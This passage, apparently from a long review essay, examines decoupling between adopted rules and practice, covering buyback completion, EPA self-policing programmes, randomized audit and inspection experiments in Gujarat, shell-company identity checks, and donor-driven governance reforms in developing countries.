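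Simkovic answers these objections with a second older study, by Bhattacharya and Dittmar, of 2,297 companies that announced buybacks between 1985 and 1995. They used the same database as Simkovic and a method that tends to overstate purchases, yet between 18% and 27% of their companies bought nothing in four years. Completion rates were also falling during their period, so if the trend had simply continued, the 2004 rate would have been lower, not higher. This is a good answer to the objections about method and sampling, but a weaker one on timing, because it still leaves eight years before the rule without data.

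The 2004 sample could also overstate completion, because companies that failed to report their purchases may have made few. Simkovic started with 510 announcements and dropped 91 because the company's reports were unavailable or lacked the required figures. If all 91 companies bought nothing, average completion would be about 64%, almost the same as before the rule. The true figure is probably well above that, since some reports will have been missing for reasons unrelated to how much the company bought.

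Even a real rise in completion need not mean that any company bought more shares. If a quarter of companies announce buybacks and buy nothing, while the rest complete 80%, the average is 60%. If the first group then stops announcing buybacks because of the new rule, the average rises to 80% although no company has changed how much it buys. The earlier calculation also predicted this kind of withdrawal when exposure becomes more likely. Investors would still benefit, because they could rely on the remaining announcements.

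The results depend heavily on how researchers count. Stephens and Weisbach's 62.6% after less than two years is hard to reconcile with Westphal and Zajac's 9% a year for much of the same decade. Part of the difference may come from the October 1987 stock market crash. Stephens and Weisbach excluded 995 announcements from the last quarter of that year as untypical, while Westphal and Zajac's period includes that quarter. A change measured by one method is therefore more informative than the level, but the SEC rule changed the method as well as the duty.

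### Voluntary environmental programmes

Environmental researchers have a comparison group that Simkovic lacked, because some companies join a voluntary programme and others in the same industry do not. King and Lenox (2000) made this comparison for Responsible Care, the chemical industry's set of environmental and safety commitments. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) cites their work as having linked joining a programme to worse performance. Most of the other studies it reviews found little connection between taking part and measurable improvement, though some programmes with monitoring and certification did better.

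Members and non-members may differ in other ways, however. A company with dirty plants has more reason than a clean one to want to appear responsible. If many such companies join, members will pollute more than non-members even if the programme does no harm. Researchers can reduce this problem by following each company over time and comparing how fast the two groups improve, but this comparison can still mislead if companies join because they expect their records to get worse.

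Toffel and Short explain the poor results with signalling theory, which concerns how people show qualities that others cannot see directly. A promise distinguishes good companies from bad ones only if the bad ones would find it too difficult or expensive to make. Regulators made many government programmes so easy to join that membership revealed little about a company. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told companies considering WasteWise, its waste-reduction programme, that they could decide how much to invest. A company could join by filling in a short online form and then invest nothing. Members of another EPA programme, Performance Track, received press release templates, posters and flags whatever results they achieved.

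### Factories that promised to police themselves

The EPA's Audit Policy requires more of companies that join. A company agrees to pay for systematic checks of whether it obeys environmental law and to report its own violations, which gives the regulator evidence against it. In return, the EPA reduces the penalties. But inspectors can't easily see how well a company monitors its own plants, so it could still make the promise and do little.

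Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when companies keep promises to regulate themselves. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on a sample of US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, and looked for improvements in the facilities' compliance practices and results. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to keep their promises.

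Regulators use both surveillance and threats to make companies obey, and Short and Toffel explain the contrasting findings on the two by how each affects normative motivation, the desire to obey because it is right. Managers who volunteer can regard the promise as their own. Regular inspections then remind them that the law matters and reassure them that competitors have to obey it too, so an honest company is less likely to lose business to a cheating one. Managers who promise because a regulator has threatened them may see the promise as a way to end the threat, and lose interest once they have made it.

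Companies that care only about money could produce the same results, because surveillance continues after a company makes its promise, while a threat often ends once the promise is made. Surveillance raises the chance of exposure. In the earlier calculation, a higher chance of exposure led a company with a cost of 6 to carry out the standard and a company with a cost of 15 not to adopt it.

Now suppose the regulator threatens a penalty of 5 for any company that refuses to promise. The second company will promise and only pretend to comply, because pretending costs it 1, less than the penalty. The company with a cost of 6 still complies. Both companies have now promised, but still only one complies, so the share of promises kept has fallen from all of them to half.

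A third possible explanation is selection. Regulators are more likely to threaten companies they have reason to suspect, and those companies would probably have kept their promises less well even without the threat. Compliance records show some of the reasons for suspicion, but inspectors also know things that aren't recorded, such as whether a plant manager returns their calls. To separate the three explanations, a regulator would have to choose at random which companies to threaten.

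Inspections are not random either, but the bias probably runs against the finding. If regulators mostly visit plants they expect to cause trouble, heavily watched plants should do worse than others. Inspectors also find more violations where they look more often. Heavily watched plants nevertheless kept their promises more often, which makes the result more convincing. But places with many inspectors may also have determined local campaigners or stricter local rules, which could explain part of the difference.

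The finding about past offenders could reflect a lack of capacity or a lack of interest. A plant may break the law repeatedly because its equipment is old and its staff badly trained, and a promise doesn't fix either problem. Or the company that owns it may have found that violations cost less than repairs. In both cases, a regulator that relies on voluntary promises will get the least improvement from the plants that need it most. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement, which deters companies with the prospect of penalties.

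In a companion study of pollution itself, Toffel and Short found that facilities that had committed to policing themselves under the Audit Policy later had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, on average. They found strong evidence of this improvement only among facilities that had obeyed the law in the past. Pollution events are a useful check on the count of violations because accidents happen whether or not an inspector is there, although somebody still has to report them.

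Regulators seem to have noticed the difference between the two groups. They inspected self-policing facilities with clean records less often, which Toffel and Short call an "inspection holiday", but did not significantly reduce their scrutiny of those with poor records. Inspecting selectively could save a small agency a lot of work. An economic model by Maxwell and Decker, which Toffel and Short discuss, predicts a bargain in which the regulator promises fewer inspections and the company invests in monitoring itself. But the model assumes that the regulator can see exactly how much the company invests, which is especially hard for an agency that has stopped visiting.

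The two studies are also in some tension. If companies keep their promises because regulators watch them, rewarding a promise with fewer inspections removes one reason to keep it. This inspection holiday may do little harm at facilities whose managers would have obeyed anyway. It may also work because inspectors still visit competitors, or because managers know that the holiday will end if they are caught. An average over several years does not show how long the holiday can last without doing damage.

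If these results carry over to AI, a company that publishes a safety framework to prevent a law is like a facility that made its promise under threat. The comparison is loose because the EPA already had a binding law and inspectors behind its voluntary programme, while most AI commitments began without either.

### What the figures say about motive

None of these datasets records companies' motives, but the figures make some explanations less likely. Delay does not explain the unused incentive plans, because every company that made grants did so when it adopted its plan, and none of the other 102 plans led to a grant later in the study. Vague wording is also an unlikely cause, because a board that has just approved a pay plan knows what making a grant means.

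Westphal and Zajac found that companies with more cash flow per share bought back slightly less, and companies with more debt bought back slightly more. If lack of money had been the main reason companies failed to complete buybacks, both results should have gone the other way. The results fit better with managers who had the cash and preferred to keep it.

People within a company can have different motives, however. The directors who approve a buyback may fully intend it to happen, while the chief executive who controls the spending does not. An outsider sees only that the company announced a policy and ignored it. The effect of the chief executive's power suggests that such disagreements matter, but it does not show what anyone intended at the time of the vote.

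Averages are also a poor guide to any particular company. Purchases differed widely between companies and years, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, while the effects of power and board ties were mostly 2 points or less, so most of the variation came from something else. A company with a powerful chief executive and a half-finished buyback did not necessarily announce the buyback for show.

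After the 1987 crash, many companies announced large buybacks and then assured credit-rating agencies that they did not mean to carry them out, according to research by Kracher and Johnson that Simkovic cites. These assurances are direct evidence of the managers' intent. Managers had a reason to tell shareholders and rating agencies different things, because shareholders like buybacks, while rating agencies worry that buybacks leave a company with less cash to repay its debts. The circumstances were unusual, though, because the SEC was encouraging companies to buy back shares to calm the market, and some managers may have thought that a reassuring announcement was a public service.

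## Field experiments on auditors and inspections

Three field experiments, none of them on AI, used randomization, whereas the American regulators in Short and Toffel's study did not choose at random which factories to watch. In two of the experiments, on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers randomly chose which plants got a stricter check. In the third, researchers tested businesses around the world that sell shell companies by sending them emails with randomly varied wording.

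### When a plant picks its own auditor

Gujarat's pollution regulator oversees about 20,000 industrial plants. Its inspections did not keep pollution within legal limits, so in 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit as well. An audit firm visits the plant three times a year, measures the pollution in its waste water and chimney gases, and reports to both the plant and the regulator. The plant chooses and pays the audit firm.

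The written rules required auditors to have technical degrees and a new certificate every two years, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report. But *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all considered the audits unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000, so auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless and gave them little more than a formal review. Industry then sued to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator didn't follow up on them, and lost.

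Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to hire a private auditor under the scheme. They put 233 of these plants, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the usual ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
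- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of the auditor's readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

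Each part makes up for a weakness in the others. A plant that can't choose its auditor could still bribe the one it gets, but re-checks make a bribed auditor easier to catch. Re-checks alone would still leave auditors with a reason to be lenient, because plants would rehire lenient ones.

To see how honest auditors were under the old rules, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants still audited that way, without warning the auditors. The colleges found about 44% of readings at these plants over the legal limit, while the auditors reported about 15% over it. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Under the new rules, the colleges found about 38% of readings over the limit and the auditors reported 33%, so false reports of compliance fell by about 80%.

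Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the plant had not hired them. This is strong evidence that the new rules changed how auditors behaved, and did not just attract more honest ones.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a separate survey about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the difference was in water pollution. For one common measure of organic waste in water, a standard deviation was about 200 milligrams per litre, so a difference of that size would be about 42 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30.

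Yet the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. It was 57% under the old rules and about 3 points higher under the new ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, and many were still over the limit afterwards, so the compliance rate alone would have suggested that the reform did nothing for the environment. The dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power or water in under 10% of cases when inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, and in more than 70% when they found pollution above ten times the limit.

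The experiment's main weakness is that it tested the four parts as a package, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The pollution that auditors reported jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus had an effect. But it began at every plant under the new rules at once, so something else could have caused the jump. The average fall in pollution also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves that average fall, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine. The experiment also lasted only two years, which may be too short for auditors and re-checkers to learn to collude.

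### Twice as many inspections

The same four researchers ran a second experiment alongside the first, on the regulator's own inspections. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) studied 960 plants and gave a random half extra inspections. In the year before the study, plants averaged about 1.2 inspections, and about 40% got fewer than the rules prescribed, according to the *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018).

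The research team provided the resources to bring half of the plants up to the prescribed minimum number of inspections. According to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs policy experiments, every plant in this half got a visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year. The extra visits were assigned at random, so the regulator had no say in where they went.

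The rate of inspection doubled, but compliance rose only slightly. This suggests that a lack of inspectors was not the main reason plants broke the law.

Duflo and colleagues attribute the weak result to which plants were visited. When the regulator chooses, half of all plants get less than one inspection a year, while those it expects to be the dirtiest may get ten. The regulator punishes extreme polluters, and the random visits found fewer of them than its own visits did.

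Duflo and colleagues used their data to build a model of the regulator and estimated that the inspections it chose for itself cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 10 plants out of 100 pollute so heavily that the regulator would close them if it knew. If it makes 50 extra visits at random, about 5 will be to those 10 plants, and the other 45 will be to plants that are clean or that break the limit by too little for the regulator to do much about it. An official whose suspicions are right only 40% of the time would send 20 of the 50 visits to the worst plants.

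That estimate is less certain than the experimental result. The experiment did not test extra inspections at plants the regulator chose, so the figure of three depends on the model's assumptions about how plants and officials behave. The figure is also an average over the inspections the regulator already makes. If the regulator has already visited the worst plants, the next inspection it chooses will probably achieve less.

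Punishment also seems to matter more than inspection. According to the supplement, the regulator inspected one plant in September 2008, with no recorded response. In January it ordered the plant to close, and within 16 days the plant had installed equipment to reduce its pollution. Two more inspections again led to no recorded response. The regulator issued a second closure order in May, and eight days later the plant changed its production process. It was allowed to reopen in June. One plant's record proves little, but it illustrates how an inspection may have no effect until the regulator acts on it.

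The regulator also sent some plants a letter reminding them of the pollution limits, but it made no significant difference, so ignorance of the rules probably wasn't the problem. About 18% of the plants never completed the final survey, mostly because they had closed. The share was similar in both halves of the sample, so the missing plants are unlikely to explain the weak result.

### Buying an anonymous company

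Both Gujarat experiments took place in one state of a developing country. The third experiment covered rich countries, poor countries and tax havens, so it is a good test of whether rules go unenforced mainly where governments are poor.

It concerned shell companies, which exist legally but do no real business. Criminals use them to hide money, because an investigator who traces a payment to a shell company may be unable to find out who owns it. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an international body that sets standards against money laundering, says authorities must be able to identify the real owner. More than 180 countries have committed to its standards. In practice, the rule works only if the businesses that set up shell companies ask customers for proof of identity.

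In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as 21 consultants who wanted to form a company and keep their affairs confidential. They sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 businesses that set up companies in 182 countries, asking what a company would cost and which identity documents they would need. Full compliance meant asking for a certified copy of a photo identity document such as a passport. In 48% of replies, the businesses fell short of this standard, and in 22% they asked for no identification.

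To compare countries, the researchers calculated how many businesses a customer would have to approach, on average, to get one offer of an untraceable company. A higher number means the rule works better.

| Where the business is | Approaches per untraceable offer |
|---|---|
| Tax havens | 25.2 |
| Developing countries | 12 |
| Rich countries | 7.8 |

Untraceable companies were therefore about three times harder to get in tax havens than in rich countries, many of which had helped to write the rule. A later paper by the same researchers and others puts the figure for rich countries at about 10, which still makes the companies easier to get there than in tax havens. Similarly, when a journalist from the American broadcaster NPR bought two companies in 2012, the seller in Belize checked his identity and the seller in Delaware did not, according to Good Authority's *For research we pretended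 to be crooks and terrorists*.

A better explanation for this pattern than lack of capacity is that some countries had given somebody the job of checking. The United States and Britain could afford to check on these businesses if Belize can. But the United States did not license the businesses that sell shell companies, while several of the countries that did regulate them had nearly perfect records. The FATF and rich countries had also put heavy pressure on tax havens to tighten their rules, and nobody was putting similar pressure on the United States.

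These explanations are less secure than the Gujarat findings, because the researchers randomized only the wording of each email, not which countries had a licensing system, and countries that have one differ from the rest in other ways. The researchers found the businesses through Google searches, so the sample may not be typical of the trade. About half of the emails in the international sample and 77% of those in a separate American sample got no answer. Some of the businesses that didn't reply may have been politely turning down a suspicious customer, but most were probably ignoring everyone. When the researchers wrote again to businesses that had never replied, with a harmless question about whether they were taking customers, more than 90% still didn't answer.

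The random part of the experiment shows how sellers respond to being told about a rule and its enforcer. Mentioning the FATF's identity rule made no significant difference to how many businesses offered an untraceable company, and neither did adding that the FATF could impose penalties. Naming the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, did have an effect on businesses in the United States:

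| Response of US businesses | Ordinary email | Email naming the IRS |
|---|---|---|
| Offered a company with no identification | 11.1% | 7.6% |
| Asked for some identification | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| Refused | 12.8% | 9.8% |
| Did not reply | 72.6% | 79.9% |

The IRS's name had more effect than the FATF's, perhaps because the IRS can punish an American business directly. But hardly any of the businesses responded by asking for identification. Most of the change came from businesses that stopped replying, much like the company in the earlier calculation that gives up a standard when exposure becomes more likely. For this rule's purpose, not replying is a fairly good result, since the customer doesn't get an untraceable company.

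Governments have tightened their rules on company ownership since then. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) repeated the exercise in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 emails. Of these, 10% led to an untraceable offer, compared with 8.7% ten years earlier. The small rise may only reflect the different businesses in the two samples, but there is no sign of improvement. Britain and the European Union promoted public registers of company owners, one of the main reforms of the decade. These registers didn't require proof, and the British one included an entry for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven".

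Findley and colleagues compared results from the first round of emails with an index of each country's laws in 2010. Businesses in countries with stricter laws asked for identification more often, but the strictness of the laws accounted for only about 17% of the variation between countries. The United States was the most striking exception among the major centres, with much worse practice than its laws would suggest.

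### How much money, and where it goes

The experiments suggest considering the size of the enforcement budget separately from who chooses and pays the auditors or inspectors and where they go. People who want a law enforced usually ask for a larger budget.

Under the old audit rules in Gujarat, spending more on audits would probably have produced more false reports, because a plant that had paid for one clean report could pay for another. Employers in New York City also pay their own auditors, who check their hiring software for bias.

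However, the audit experiment changed more than the routing. The new audits cost nearly twice as much as the old ones, before counting the re-checks. Duflo and colleagues argue that higher pay alone would have achieved little, because an unchecked auditor can keep the extra money and still invent the readings. That is plausible, but they did not test it. They estimate the full cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on cleaner equipment, and the benefits of lower pollution at about $7,300. Both figures are tentative.

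Randomly assigning auditors was part of the solution in one Gujarat experiment, because plants wanted lenient auditors and could no longer choose them. In the other experiment, randomly choosing which plants to inspect was part of the problem, because officials had some idea which plants were dirty and were trying to find them. Random visits might have worked better than the officials' own choices if the officials had been taking bribes to stay away from the worst polluters.

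An enforcement body also needs information to choose well where to inspect. The Gujarat regulator had years of files on its plants, but Duflo and colleagues still judged its knowledge of their pollution poor. A new regulator without such files can't yet choose much better than chance, so it may have to start with random inspections and use the results to decide where to inspect next.

Changing who pays the auditor need not cost the government much. In the experiment, the researchers raised the money for the central pool, but a regulator could charge every plant a fee and hire the auditors itself. The plants would still pay for the audits and would lose only the choice of auditor. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no audit market, in any industry, that worked this way.

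## Government reforms in developing countries

Gujarat's plants had to submit audits because an Indian court required it. Governments in developing countries have also adopted many rules at the urging of foreign lenders and aid agencies, known as donors. *The Limits of Institutional Reform in Development* (Andrews, 2013) describes how quickly promoting such reforms became a large part of donors' work. Only 18 of the 2,782 projects that the World Bank started before 1980 dealt with public administration, law or justice. Between 2000 and 2010, projects likely to include reforms to how government works made up 65% of its operations.

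Reforms often fell short of their goals. In 2003, foreign advisers proposed reforms that would give Afghanistan a stable central state under the rule of law within seven years. Seven years and billions of dollars later, the country had many new laws, but critics still called its government corrupt and inefficient.

### Reforms as signals

Andrews, who studies public policy at Harvard, argues that governments adopt many of these reforms as signals. A government that announces a reform looks responsible to donors and keeps their support, even if the reform solves no problem at home.

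His main examples concern how governments plan, spend and account for public money. In *PFM reform* (2013), he notes that up to 100 countries had adopted international accounting standards for the public sector, and that governments across the developing world had begun to plan budgets several years ahead. Their budget documents improved, but officials often didn't spend the money as planned. Treasuries and budget departments became more capable, while the local offices that had to use the new procedures remained weak and saw little point in them.

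Andrews thinks all governments are tempted to signal, but more so under three conditions:

- The government depends on outsiders. A country negotiating a loan, for example, has to persuade the lender that it can manage money.
- Its problems are complex, involve many parties and have no clear answer.
- Outsiders already promote a "best practice". A government that adopts it looks legitimate even if the practice doesn't suit the country, and one that refuses looks irresponsible even if it has good reasons.

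Andrews also describes three weaknesses of reforms that governments adopt as signals. First, their designers ignore local politics and habits. Argentina's rules to limit government spending and borrowing failed because political leaders ignored them, which he says any observer of the country's politics could have predicted. Second, the designers specify the solution in great detail but underestimate what it takes to make it work. Donors encouraged most African countries to adopt international private-sector accounting standards by passing laws and creating professional and oversight bodies, on the assumption that people there already saw the value of disclosure. Third, the reforms involve too few people. A minister or budget director can adopt a new accounting system, but it works only if staff in ministries, provinces and districts enter the data.

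These weaknesses are better evidence that a reform will fail than of why the government adopted it. They would make sense in a reform meant only to impress donors, since a donor in the capital doesn't see what a district clerk records. But a sincere minister with a tight deadline and a foreign consultant could easily make the same mistakes.

### Announcing the same reform twice

Andrews gives more direct evidence in *Good Governance* (2013), where he compares countries' reforms with their scores on international governance indices. Depending on the index, 50% to 70% of the countries he examined scored lower in 2008 than in 1998, despite their reforms. Senegal's score fell by a quarter of a point after 75 World Bank projects that included public sector reform.

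Andrews acknowledges that these indices are a poor guide to change over time. The compilers of one, the Worldwide Governance Indicators, rescaled it each time to keep the world average at zero, so if every country had improved equally, no score would have risen. About half of countries would fall on such an index even if reforms had no effect on their relative positions. Reforming countries therefore seem to have done worse than others only if well over 50% of them fell.

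Benin's history is more informative because it includes what the government did after announcing reforms. In the 1990s the country was coming out of decades of Marxist-Leninist rule and needed outside help. It announced privatisations and cuts to its civil service, and the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) supported it generously. In 1996 its score for government effectiveness was around zero, the seventh best in Africa. Studies later found that civil servants who seemed to have lost their jobs were back on the payroll under contract. By 2001 the score had fallen to −0.48.

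The government announced more reforms between 2002 and 2004, including some it had promised before. The score recovered to −0.35 in 2003, then fell to −0.51 by 2008 as these reforms failed too. Andrews thinks donors reward governments for making the same promises again.

The recovery in 2003 was only 0.13 points, which is small for an index based on perceptions. Andrews also blames political tensions and lack of capacity for the later failures, and he calls his account one of many possible interpretations. A government that sincerely wanted reform but couldn't get it past its opponents might have had a similar record. Benin is therefore better evidence that approval followed announcements than that its leaders never meant to reform. Approval also followed the announcement of American pay plans that boards never used.

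The earlier calculation implies that aid that rewards adoption should attract more adopters without making any of them more likely to carry out the reform. Such aid encourages implementation only if donors find out what happened afterwards and withhold money for long enough to hurt the government. Benin's government risked losing support when its reforms failed, but it could improve its standing by announcing another reform.

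### Targets that a government can easily meet

Donors make grants and cheap loans depend on meeting targets for reform. In *Aiming at the Wrong Targets*, Buntaine, Parks and Buch (2017) link the poor results of donors' efforts to build institutions to the kind of targets they use. One of the three, summarising the argument for the Washington think tank Brookings in *Why developing countries get stuck with weak institutions*, writes that donors encourage governments to choose targets that measure what an institution looks like more than what it does. Governments often pick easy targets to secure the money. For example, a government can set up courts and appoint judges who are independent on paper, while tacitly accepting interference in their work.

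Donors' staff also benefit from easy targets. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) points out that donors can easily justify training sessions and completed reforms in a year-end report, even if the government performs no better. A target such as shorter delays in court would be riskier for both the donor and the government, because the government might miss it for reasons neither controls.

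Donor money can't be the whole explanation, because Andrews describes a similar pattern in the US federal government, which has no donors. In recent decades it has repeatedly adopted new forms of performance budgeting, set up offices to make multi-year forecasts and changed its accounting rules, but few observers would say its budget has become more strategic or easier to manage. Andrews suggests the government is signalling to taxpayers. This stretches the theory, because almost any disappointing reform could then count as a signal to somebody.

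### Looking like a state

Pritchett and colleagues ask how a state can go through decades of reform and still be unable to carry out its policies. Part of their answer is isomorphic mimicry, in which an organisation copies the outward form of institutions that work elsewhere but does not acquire their function. They build on DiMaggio and Powell's work on why organisations become alike.

A ministry can earn legitimacy by providing good services or by showing that its methods follow international best practice. If donors and politicians accept best practice as sufficient evidence, a manager has little reason to try an unfamiliar method that might work better, because its failure would be harder to defend than the failure of a best practice. Staff then tend to do only what the rules require.

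Mozambique's budget system is a good example of reform that went further on paper than in practice, because assessors graded the two separately. After the civil war, the country revised its financial laws and introduced a computer system that moved money more efficiently. It scored higher than every African country except South Africa and Mauritius on a framework that donors use to assess public finances. But the indicators of form, such as laws and procedures, averaged a B, while the indicators of practice averaged a C. Budget documents were exemplary, but there was little reliable information on how money was spent, especially by state-owned companies and the offices that deliver services.

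A gap of one grade is not huge, and in every country good laws may be easier to achieve than good practice. Judging whether Mozambique was unusual would require comparing its gap with those of other countries. Officials in its ministries told researchers that nobody had asked them what system they needed, and that the new one required management skills they didn't have. Their accounts fit Andrews's point about involving too few people. They also suggest that lack of capacity was part of the problem, and contain no sign that the officials themselves were pretending.

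The gap was more visible in Solomon Islands. After violent unrest in the early 2000s, a large international mission set out to restore security and justice. Its showcase projects included a modern courthouse and jail, which cost millions of dollars. In its first year the courthouse was used only twice, and the jail had a handful of inmates. Meanwhile, a backlog of 800 cases kept growing, magistrates seldom visited, and officials got paid only when funds were available.

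Delay could still explain the first-year figures, since a courthouse may fill up once magistrates start to come. But a general lack of money is a poor explanation, because someone paid millions for the buildings. The shortage was at least partly a choice about what to fund. Donors can photograph a courthouse and hold an opening ceremony, while magistrates' pay is a yearly cost that gives them nothing similar to show.

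Evidence from India's schools suggests that extra resources may not help much either. In 1996, researchers found 48% of teachers absent in the rural areas they surveyed. A national programme began paying for better buildings, more teachers and more training in 2001. When the researchers returned in 2008, enrolment was higher and many schools were in better condition, but their preliminary figure for teacher absence was still 48%.

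### Too much, too soon

The other part of the answer is premature load bearing, which means giving an organisation overly demanding tasks before it has learned to do simpler ones. Kar, Pritchett and colleagues (2019), in *Doing business in a deals world*, compare it to driving a heavy truck across a half-built bridge, which collapses so that the builders have to start again.

Suppose a government with a few poorly paid building inspectors adopts a rich country's building code. The inspectors can't check every application properly, and builders who face long delays offer them bribes to approve plans unseen. If the pressure is stronger than the inspectors' motivation to do the job well, more and more of them give in. Eventually new inspectors learn from colleagues that approving plans unseen is how the office works. An easier code might have given the same inspectors a chance to get into the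 habit of enforcing it.

Pritchett and colleagues say that a country in this position is in a capability trap. Its ability to carry out policies grows very slowly or not at all, while constant reform hides the lack of progress. The usual remedies may not help. A better policy will also fail if it is just as demanding. Staff who receive training may return to an office where nobody uses it. Extra spending goes to the same organisation. A donor can set up a separate unit to run its own project well, but such units often need too many skilled people and too much money for the government to extend them to the whole country.

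This makes the theory hard to test. If new policies, training, more money and successful projects are all ways in which failure continues, almost anything a struggling government does will seem to confirm it. The theory would be more convincing if it predicted which states will stop failing. It does make one fairly clear prediction, that lowering the demands on a weak organisation should improve its work more than training its staff while the demands stay the same.

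### Three hundred years to reach Singapore

To show how slow progress has been, Pritchett and colleagues calculated how long weak states would need to catch up with Singapore. They rescaled an index of government effectiveness so that Somalia, the lowest, scored 1 and Singapore scored 10. Myanmar, their worked example, scored 2.5 in 2008, sixty years after independence.

- Average progress since independence: (2.5 − 1) / 60 = 0.025 points a year
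- Time to reach Singapore's level: (10 − 2.5) / 0.025 = 300 years

They assume that Myanmar started at Somalia's level. This is generous, because if it started any higher, its average progress was even slower.

The assumption of a constant pace is much harder to defend. By the same method, Singapore went from 1 to 10 in the 43 years from independence in 1965 to 2008, or about 0.21 points a year. At that pace, Myanmar would need about 36 years. Few countries have matched Singapore, but it shows that a state's pace can be far above 0.025 points a year. Pritchett and colleagues recognise that a sixty-year average can also hide a long decline followed by a rapid recovery, or the reverse.

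The estimate also depends heavily on the score. Myanmar would need 210 years if its score were 3 instead of 2.5, and 480 years if it were 2. Half a point is a small difference on a scale that depends on people's opinions of governments. Estimates based on two other indices are 500 and 750 years.

Pritchett and colleagues also used yearly scores from 1985 to 2009, which let them measure recent change directly. Myanmar would match the quality of Singapore's bureaucracy in 72 years at its own recent pace, but it would never match Singapore on corruption, which was getting worse in Myanmar. The 300-year figure is therefore best read as an illustration of how little progress Myanmar had made, not as a forecast.

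The yearly scores are better evidence of a general trap. Across all the countries, the median change was zero for both bureaucracy and corruption, though this may be partly because the scale moves in coarse steps and misses small improvements. Among the 30 countries with the worst bureaucracies, nearly all had declined. That figure exaggerates the problem, because the countries with the lowest scores today will include many whose scores recently fell.

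### Legal waiting times and real ones

Researchers can use business permits to compare written rules with practice in many countries. For its *Doing Business* reports, the World Bank asked local lawyers and accountants how long a typical firm would take to comply fully with various rules. In separate surveys, it asked managers how long the same procedures had taken.

In *How Business is Done and the 'Doing Business' Indicators*, Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett (2010) compared the official times for getting permits and licences with the times firms reported in over 100 countries. The median legal time for a construction permit was 210 days, while firms reported an average of 59. Reported times also varied widely within countries. In Ecuador, where starting a business officially took 65 days, 265 firms reported getting an operating licence. A tenth of them got it within about a day, while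 another tenth waited 60 days or more.

Stricter rules hardly affected the firms that got their permits quickly. The predicted wait for a fairly fast firm (at the 25th percentile) was only 2.7 days longer in a country with a legal time of 601 days than in one with a legal time of 77. For a slow firm (at the 90th percentile), it was 130 days longer. In *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (2015), Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett conclude that strict rules in a weak state create room for "deals", in which a firm's treatment depends on its connections or on what it pays.

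Some of the gap could have more innocent explanations. The lawyers and accountants had in mind a standard firm in the largest city, and many of the surveyed firms may have had simpler projects. An efficient office may also take less time than the experts expect. But the survey counts only firms that obtained a permit, so it misses firms that gave up or built without one. Changes over time are more informative. When a country's legal time fell, the times that firms reported were as likely to rise as to fall, so a government could improve its World Bank ranking without making life easier for business.

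Governments had reason to care about the ranking because foreign investors read it. India rose from 130th to 100th in a single year, but Kar and colleagues note that its rise was much smaller when researchers used the same method for every year. Andrews gives the example of Georgia, which won a World Bank award in 2008 for improving its business rules. Georgia did cut its regulations, but competition and employment stagnated. This is closer to means-ends decoupling, since the government carried out the reform but didn't get the jobs it wanted.

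### When stricter rules lower compliance

Kar and colleagues looked at whether the effect of a strict rule depends on the strength of the state. They used 136 national surveys, each with at least 30 firms that reported on construction permits, and calculated the share of those firms that got a permit within 15 days. They treated such quick permits as a sign that officials probably didn't check the application properly. They also scored each country's state capability from 0 to 10.

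In one of their estimates, which adjusts for income and other differences between countries, adding 100 days to the legal time changes the share of quick permits by 7 − 3C percentage points, where C is the capability score. The share falls by 8 points in a country with a score of 5, as one would expect from a stricter rule, but rises by 4 points in a country with a score of 1, roughly Sudan's level. This suggests that stricter rules can reduce compliance in very weak states.

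The result fits the idea of premature load bearing, but it is statistically weak. Even for a state with a score of 0, where the formula gives its largest increase, chance alone would produce an estimate at least that far from zero about a quarter of the time. The data better support a more modest claim, that strict rules have less effect on waiting times where the state is weaker. Kar and colleagues say that their results describe a pattern and don't establish a cause.

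Quick permits are also an uncertain sign of non-compliance, because a firm may get one through a bribe or because the permit office is well run. In Sudan, 94% of firms got their permits within 15 days, but so did 83% of firms in Malaysia, which has a far more capable government.

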